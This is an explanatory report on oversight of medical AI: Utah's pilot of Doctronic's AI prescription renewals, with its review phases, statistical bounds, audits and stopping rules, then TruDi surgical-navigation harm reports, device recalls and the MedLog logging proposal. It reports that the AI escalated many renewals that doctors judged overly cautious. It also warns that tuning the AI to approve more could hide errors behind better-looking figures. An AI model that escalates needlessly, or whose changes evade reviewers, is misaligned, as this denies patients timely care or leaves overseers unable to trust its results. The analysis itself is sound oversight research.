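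State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules for the pilot under a 2024 law that lets a state office suspend regulations while companies test AI products. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

### What the agreement allows

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the state and the company signed it in October 2025. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries in nine classes, from vitamins and allergy tablets to antidepressants,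 birth control and blood thinners. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and the company also left out all injectable drugs.

A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The program looks up the patient in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, to check for a more recent prescription.
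3. The AI asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests.
4. If the AI judges the renewal appropriate under clinical guidelines, it sends the prescription to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor licensed in Utah, which the agreement calls escalation.

The AI must escalate if, for example, Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, or the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, and a language model checks every conversation.

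Doctors' review shrinks in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal decision, before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the first phase differ. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, says it covers the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The agreement twice gives the number as the first 250 patients, with no separate count for each class. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives 250 patients. The state can amend the terms in writing, but its later letter and memo about the pilot don't mention a change to this number. At 250 prescriptions per class, the nine classes would require 2,250 reviews. If instead 250 patients renewed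 one drug each and were spread evenly over the classes, there would be about 28 reviews per class.

Accounts of the second phase differ too. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the company will check a 10% sample, but the signed terms require doctors to review every decision for 1,000 patients.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The reviewers, who were Doctronic's own physicians according to Fierce Healthcare, agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

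For every 1,000 requests, the AI would therefore recommend 720 renewals, of which reviewers would accept 655 and question 65. It would escalate the other 280, of which 193 would need a doctor and 87 would not.

A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually thought the AI had gathered enough information. This raised the share of renewals accepted by at least one physician to 97%. The extra review could only raise the figure, because the second physician did not check the renewals that the first had accepted. If the second physician had also checked those and questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted 86% of all the renewals.

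According to *Healthcare AI*, slides that Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a reasonable standard for borderline cases, but the reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked a patient on blood thinners about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, two physicians could read its notes and agree that the renewal was fine.

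The state had cited company data in which the AI matched doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The figure appears to come from a study of 500 urgent-care visits by a team that included Doctronic's founders. The AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of those cases, but its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. The study was weak evidence about renewals, because treating an urgent-care patient is a different task from renewing a drug that someone has taken for years.

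About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its AI and the physicians disagreed. An outside team found weaknesses by attacking the system, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

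### The dispute over the pilot

In a May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) argues that slow renewals are dangerous too. It cites an estimate that failing to take prescribed medicines is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. It also says that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. An AI could help with only some cases of missed medicines, since some people stop taking a drug because of its cost or side effects.

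The memo also points out that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny. A doctor covering for a colleague may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent test results, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor. But the office concedes that recent test results and examinations matter most in long-term illness, and that neither Surescripts nor a chat with an AI reliably supplies them.

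The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal requires a fresh look at dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients could otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that blood thinners can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. When he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their situation has changed.

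The state refused the next day. Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) gives as the main reason that a physician still approved every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. It adds that the state can modify or cancel the pilot if it misses safety benchmarks. The reply is strong for phase one, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later phases, when patients will receive drugs that no physician has approved in advance. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Axios that physicians would remain involved throughout.

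The state did take up several of the critics' points. In its memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before each renewal of three blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned operations, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. These patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file. The laboratory requirement is hard to reconcile with the memo's description of the list as already excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring.

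The office decided against requiring access to patients' full medical records, because this would shut out people without a regular doctor. Doctronic would instead have to encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video visit, and record the reason if they declined. The office also wanted Doctronic to delete the statement that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" from its terms of service.

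The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in a June letter to the board that agreement between the AI and physicians does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, before any renewals go out without a physician's approval. Stanford Law School reported in March that no independent evaluation was planned, but the state has since started one.

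Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one. The agreement runs for 12 months from 24 October 2025, and the state can extend it once, by up to another 12 months.

### What 250 clean reviews can show

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious errors, meaning renewals that could kill or permanently injure a patient. The true error rate could still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, we look for the rate p at which n reviews would all be clean only 5% of the time:

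(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. The rule of three approximates it as 3/n, which gives 12% for 25 reviews, slightly above the exact figure.

| Reviews without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11% | 1 in 9 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1 in 84 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 1 in 420 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 |

A clean first phase would therefore be compatible with a serious error in one of every 84 renewals. For a class of drugs with 25 reviews, the bound is so high that a clean result would be almost no evidence of safety. Blood thinners could have that few reviews, because they make up only five of the 192 drugs. Even 1,250 clean reviews, the total for the first two phases if each patient renews one drug, would be compatible with up to 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals.

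The real numbers could be less favourable. If the AI escalates 28% of 250 requests, only 180 recommended renewals remain to be tested, and the bound rises to 1.7%. A patient who renews four drugs adds four reviews, but they are not independent, because one mistake by the AI, such as failing to ask about kidney disease, could make all four renewals wrong.

If reviewers found one serious error, they would need to check about 4,700 renewals instead of 3,000 to show that the rate of serious errors is below 1 in 1,000.

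These figures are upper bounds, so the AI could be far safer than they suggest. The state can also consider other evidence, such as that many drugs on the list are unlikely to cause serious harm. But the state should base the number of reviews on how rare errors must be to be acceptable, and the first phase has too few reviews to reliably detect rare errors.

### Testing the AI before doctors step back

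Phase one protects patients because a doctor can stop a bad renewal. It is less suitable as a test because the reviewers start from the AI's decision and may be prone to automation bias. A shadow trial would avoid this. Patients would answer the AI's questions and then talk to a doctor, who would decide on the renewal without seeing the AI's notes or recommendation. Researchers could compare the two decisions and find out what the doctor learned that the AI missed.

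A shadow trial can't show what would have happened to patients whose renewals the doctor refused but the AI would have approved. Patients may also answer questions differently when the AI's decision determines whether they get their pills.

When the AI and the doctor reach different decisions, somebody has to judge which was better, because doctors renew drugs by mistake too. In a blinded independent review, two physicians who don't work for the company would judge each case separately, and a third would settle disagreements. The reviewers would see the patient's full record and the notes from both conversations, but not who had made which decision. They would also need to review a random sample of cases in which the AI and the doctor agreed, because both could have been wrong.

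This design would test the state's argument that ordinary renewals aren't very safe either. If doctors made a serious error in 1% of renewals and the AI in 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 renewals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both made serious errors in fewer than one in 1,000 renewals, researchers would need many more.

Seeded errors, like the mammograms with false "normal" tags, could test both the AI and its reviewers. Actors could test the AI by posing as patients with a known reason not to renew, such as someone who takes the blood thinner apixaban and mentions black stools only in passing. The AI should escalate all of these cases. Researchers could test the reviewers by adding wrong approvals to their queue, while making sure no pharmacy received the prescriptions.

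If reviewers caught 32 of 40 seeded errors, their catch rate would be about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 65% to 90%. Reviewers with that catch rate could have missed some serious errors in the first phase, so the upper bound on the serious error rate from its 250 clean reviews would rise from 1.2% to about 1.5%. With a catch rate of 65%, it would be 1.8%.

### Auditing the renewals that nobody questioned

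Once doctors stop reviewing every renewal, they will still see the escalated cases. But flagged cases like these can't show how many errors went unflagged.

Two versions of the AI could each receive 10,000 requests, approve 7,200 and escalate 2,800, with doctors judging 69% of each version's escalations appropriate. Anyone who reviewed only the escalations would see identical results, even if the first version wrongly approved seven dangerous renewals and the second wrongly approved 144.

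A random audit of the approvals would distinguish the two versions. In a 5% sample, or 360 renewals, the second version would have about seven dangerous approvals on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000. The first version would have none about 70% of the time. An audit of this size can reveal a bad system quickly, but it can't establish that a good one makes errors in fewer than one in 1,000 renewals.

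The third phase of the Utah pilot includes monthly reviews of 5% to 10% of renewals, which the Utah Department of Commerce describes as random sampling. This is much better than reviewing only escalations, but a fixed percentage produces very few reviews in a small programme. If Doctronic processed 400 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain only 20, and collecting 3,000 reviews would take 150 months. If a software update raised the rate of serious errors to 1%, reviewers would take an average of five months to find the first one. With 10,000 renewals a month, they would review 500 and probably find one within about a week. The agreement could solve this by setting a minimum number of reviews as well as a percentage.

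A purely random sample also spends most of its reviews on low-risk drugs. If 200 of 10,000 renewals are for blood thinners, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them. The state could instead require reviews of 100 blood-thinner renewals and 400 others, and then weight the results:

estimated errors = 200 × (error rate for blood thinners) + 9,800 × (error rate for other drugs)

If reviewers found two errors among the 100 blood thinner renewals and one among the 400 others, the weighted estimate would be 4 errors for blood thinners plus 24.5 for other drugs, or about 29 in 10,000 renewals. The unweighted rate, three in 500, would give 60. Most of the weighted estimate comes from the single error among the other drugs, so the total would still be very uncertain, but the state would know much more about errors with blood thinners.

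What auditors look at matters as much as how many cases they check. Radiologists auditing chest X-rays that an AI reported as normal can at least look at the same image again. But in a prescription renewal, the crucial fact may be something the AI never asked about. An auditor can't find it by reading the conversation and would have to call the patient or get records from other doctors.

The agreement also requires Doctronic to report any harm from a renewal that it learns of. These reports can reveal errors the audit missed, but a patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may not connect the two.

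### Deciding in advance when to stop

The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. It also requires the company to report measures such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but the pilot's terms don't define a passing result. Officials would therefore have to decide after the fact whether a disappointing result was bad enough to hold the pilot back, and both they and the company would have reasons to continue.

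Utah set pass marks for a second pilot, in which Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which they review before renewal, and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail the first test, and so would the 97% rate that includes second opinions. The comparison is rough because the drugs are different, and Legion's physicians may not count a request for more information as a disagreement.

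An AI can also wrongly pass or fail by chance. To get above 98%, Legion can have at most four disagreements in 250 requests. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about 13% of the time, while one with a true rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are, so four requests for a routine blood test would count the same as four potentially fatal renewals.

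A stopping rule for serious errors would address this. For example, in an audit of 3,000 approved renewals, the rule could restore review before dispatch after either the first serious error or the second. The table shows how often each version would interrupt the programme.

| True rate of serious errors | Stop at the first error | Stop at the second error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 4% |
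| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 80% |
| 1 in 500 | 99.8% | 98% |

Stopping at the first error gives more protection but would interrupt a very safe system about a quarter of the time. That may be acceptable if stopping only means that doctors review every renewal until they find the cause, since patients would still get their drugs. The company would need to keep enough doctors available for this, because patients could be left waiting if it had already let most of its reviewers go. Cancelling the pilot would require stronger evidence than one error.

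The rules also have to cover changes to the AI, because reviews that found no problems with one version may not apply to the next. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many escalations overly cautious. TechTarget reports that the state's office welcomes overcaution at this stage and isn't in a hurry to reduce it.

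Tuning could easily introduce more errors than the early reviews would suggest. Of 1,000 requests, the AI now escalates about 193 that need a doctor and 87 that don't. If a new version approved 60 of the 87 but also ten of the 193, 60 renewals would be faster, but about 1.3% of all approvals would be cases a doctor should have seen. The company would also report fewer overcautious escalations, which would look like an improvement. To find the ten, doctors would have to review the new version's approvals.

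The state could require a new round of full review after any change that affects which renewals the AI approves. It should also require one when new drugs are added. Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe, but reviews of blood-pressure tablets would provide little evidence about whether the AI asks the right questions before renewing an injection.

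## Surgical navigation: what reports of harm can show

Doctronic has to tell Utah about any harm it learns of, and companies that sell medical devices in the United States have a similar duty to the FDA. Such reports can reveal a failure that no detector or audit caught, but they are poor evidence of how often the failure happens or what caused it. The reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, are poor evidence of both.

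### The TruDi case

The sinuses are close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain with blood. During sinus surgery, a navigation system tracks the surgeon's instrument and shows its position on a scan of the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi navigation system. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

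According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), the FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. It has received at least 100 since. The later reports describe injuries to at least ten people between late 2021 and November 2025, most of which allegedly happened because TruDi gave surgeons the wrong locations for their instruments. In one report, a surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull. In two others, patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

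If these allegations are true, the failures were silent, because the screen looks the same whether or not it shows the instrument in the right place.

Both stroke patients have sued in Texas. Erin Ralph, who had surgery in June 2022, alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Her lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the carotid artery. Donna Fernihough, who had surgery in May 2023, alleges that Acclarent rushed the technology to market and set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. The same surgeon, a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both women.

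Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence that TruDi or its AI caused any of the injuries. It says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, partly because a court order protects the records.

Even a proven navigation error would not necessarily be the AI's error. Any navigation system has to match the scan to the patient's head, and a poor match makes the instrument appear in the wrong place on the screen. The machine-learning features that Reuters describes don't do this matching. Mistaking an artery for bone would be an AI error, but an instrument that appears 5 mm from its true position could be the result of a poor match.

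### Why the number of reports proves so little

The FDA keeps the reports in a public database called MAUDE. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, manufacturers, distributors and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily. A report gives the device, the dates, the type of event and a short description, so an investigator can learn what the software displayed only if someone wrote it down.

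The FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that it removes trade secrets from them, and that several reports can concern the same incident. Staff may also fail to connect an injury with a device, as *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* points out. This is especially likely when the device fails silently.

The rise in TruDi reports is too large to be chance. Eight reports in three years is fewer than three a year, and 100 in four years is 25 a year, about nine times as many. But the number of reports depends on three things:

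reports = operations × harm rate × share of harms reported

The FDA's database contains only the reports. The table shows how two hypothetical products, each with two reports in its first year, could both reach 20 reports.

| | Operations | Harm rate | Harms | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, both products | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Later year, product A | 8,000 | 0.5% | 40 | 50% | 20 |
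| Later year, product B | 2,000 | 5% | 100 | 20% | 20 |

Reports of harm could rise tenfold because a product has become ten times as dangerous. They could also rise tenfold if the product is as safe as before, but surgeons use it four times as often and are two and a half times as likely to report a harm. Either explanation, or something in between, could apply to TruDi.

A count of operations would help but would not be enough. Product A's reports per 1,000 operations still rise from 1 to 2.5 because people report a larger share of the harms. News coverage and lawsuits can increase reporting, and so can the AI label if it gives surgeons something new to suspect. An investigator could compare TruDi with similar navigation systems without machine learning over the same years. If those systems' reports per operation rose as much as TruDi's, the AI would be an unlikely cause of the increase.

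The same gaps affect other AI devices. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The true number of AI errors could be higher or lower. For example, at least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one. It blamed some of the others on problems with displaying the data, but declined to explain every case fully.

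A lack of reports is no more informative. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 reported events, including 30 injuries and one death, for 36 of the 691 devices it examined. The other 95% had none. Some of those devices may be very safe, some may have few users, and some may fail in ways that nobody has noticed.

### What recalls add

A recall is better evidence of a fault than a report, because the company has accepted that something needs correcting. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Of those recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance.

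The researchers say this is about double the figure for all devices cleared through the same route, 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The comparison is about how early the recalls came, not how many devices had one, although Reuters describes it as twice the recall rate. Only 3.4% of the AI devices had a recall in their first year.

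AI devices may also seem to be recalled early because so many of them are new. Suppose a device is equally likely to have a recall in each year on the market. Half of the recalls will fall in the first year if researchers follow the devices for two years, but only a tenth will if they follow them for ten. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they had little follow-up for devices cleared after 2022.

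The researchers reached the total of 182 by counting each pairing of a recall number with a device, so it could include the same fault several times.

The study doesn't show how many recalls were due to AI. Manufacturers attributed 109 of them to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delayed or lost functions. Either group could include AI errors, ordinary software bugs and broken sensors. Another 27 concerned physical or biochemical hazards, which an algorithm is unlikely to have caused. The study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a company could have corrected an AI error without appearing in the figures.

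Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). This supports testing devices on patients before release, though the results of a later study were less clear. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled. They estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the recall rate by 39%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a rate 16% lower to one 3.5 times as high. They also sorted the FDA's reports by type of problem, but the standard codes they used put AI systems and other software in one category, so researchers can't separate the two using the codes alone.

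### Who has to watch devices in use

As of December 2026, the FDA relies mainly on manufacturers and hospitals to report problems, and its own capacity has shrunk. Current and former staff told Reuters that an FDA unit of about 40 AI scientists lost about 15 in 2025. The scientists had tried to "break" devices' models and had checked whether performance deteriorated over time. The US health department says it applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products and is still recruiting.

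The FDA is considering more monitoring for devices that use generative AI, such as language models. In an August 2026 discussion paper, summarised in Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it proposes rating devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The most independent devices are systems that prescribe drugs by themselves, as Doctronic's would in the later phases of the Utah pilot. The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for more monitoring afterwards.

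*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, from the consultancy Innolitics, lists the monitoring options: repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, and checking for drift. Innolitics thinks the exchange would save companies money and give the FDA more evidence. That is true only if the monitoring takes place, and few AI tools have had a plan for it.

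None of this is a rule yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, runs a separate network for reporting problems with medical devices and opened it to AI errors in August 2026. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November that reports had begun to arrive and that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) notes that he gave no timetable, contract value or hospital names. The evaluation could be more informative than the reporting network if the participating hospitals also count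 how often they use each device.

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale and report serious incidents. The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. They must also collect performance data for as long as the system is in use. Hospitals must assign competent people to oversee the system and must retain any logs they control for at least six months.

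These extra duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), a new law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other European safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

### Developers or clinicians

American healthcare providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices. They argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. A developer knows how it trained the model and can compare errors from many hospitals, whereas a surgeon sees only the output on the screen. The FDA has also emphasised that clinicians can't feasibly check everything a generative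 system produces, according to Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) in *A global log for medical AI*.

The case for holding clinicians responsible is that they know the patient and decide whether to act on the output. A surgeon can compare the screen with what the endoscope shows and stop if the two disagree. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks the FDA to consider the presence and qualifications of a human reviewer when it rates a device's risk, though it does not ask for clinicians to take the blame. This is reasonable if the reviewer reliably catches errors, which even very experienced radiologists failed to do in the mammography experiment. The FDA should lower a device's risk rating for having a reviewer only as far as tests show that reviewers catch the device's mistakes.

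The providers have the better argument about silent failures, since it is unfair to hold a clinician responsible for an error that nothing revealed. Their argument is weaker when the hospital itself causes the failure, as happened with Boston's thyroid alert. Hospitals also have to decide who may act, and Schabacker advises them to do so before they introduce a device. Health Data Management adds that somebody needs to be responsible for overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit and declaring it safe to use again.

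### What a log should record

Neither side can show who was at fault without a record of what the software did. Noori and colleagues propose a standard log called MedLog, which creates a record with nine fields each time a medical AI runs. The table applies these fields to a navigation system like TruDi.

| Field | Possible entry | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Time, and an identifier for the operation | When the problem began, and how many operations used the AI |
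| Model | Exact version of the model | Whether errors began with an update |
| User | Surgeon, and the program that ran the model | Whether errors cluster at one hospital |
| Target | Patient | Which medical record to check |
| Inputs | Scan, tracking data, and the match between scan and head | Whether the AI received bad data |
| Internal artefacts | Confidence scores and intermediate results | Whether the software had signs of trouble that it didn't show |
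| Outputs | Anatomical labels, suggested path, and position on the screen | What the surgeon should have seen |
| Outcomes | Injuries, and findings from later scans | Whether the patient came to harm |
| Feedback | Surgeon's comments | Whether anybody noticed a problem |

An investigator would also need a record of what appeared on the screen, including any warnings, and of how the surgeon responded. At Penda Health, pop-ups did not always appear, so a log of the AI's warnings would not show which ones clinicians saw. A log of the displayed position also cannot show where the instrument really was, so the investigator would need independent evidence, such as the endoscope's video or a later scan of the injury.

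Researchers have already used logs to find one silent failure. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used MedLog for 114 days with BEACON, an AI that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's circulation or breathing may be about to fail. The predicted risk fell as the latest laboratory results got older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. A doctor would have seen only a reassuringly low score. The researchers could find the pattern because the logs included the age of the results, the score and the outcome for the same patients.

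The logs also confirmed that alarms were frequent just after admission, a problem staff had noticed. About 16.5% of alarms came in the first hour, when doctors were already at the bedside, so the hospital stopped sending them those alarms. If it keeps logging the alarms, it can check later whether any would have helped.

MedLog creates its first entry before the AI produces an answer, so the log still includes calculations that crash. But if the program never starts, MedLog records nothing. The hospital therefore has to compare the number of records with a count from another source, such as the operating-theatre schedule. If surgeons used the system in 40 operations last week and the log contains only 31, someone should find out what happened in the other nine.
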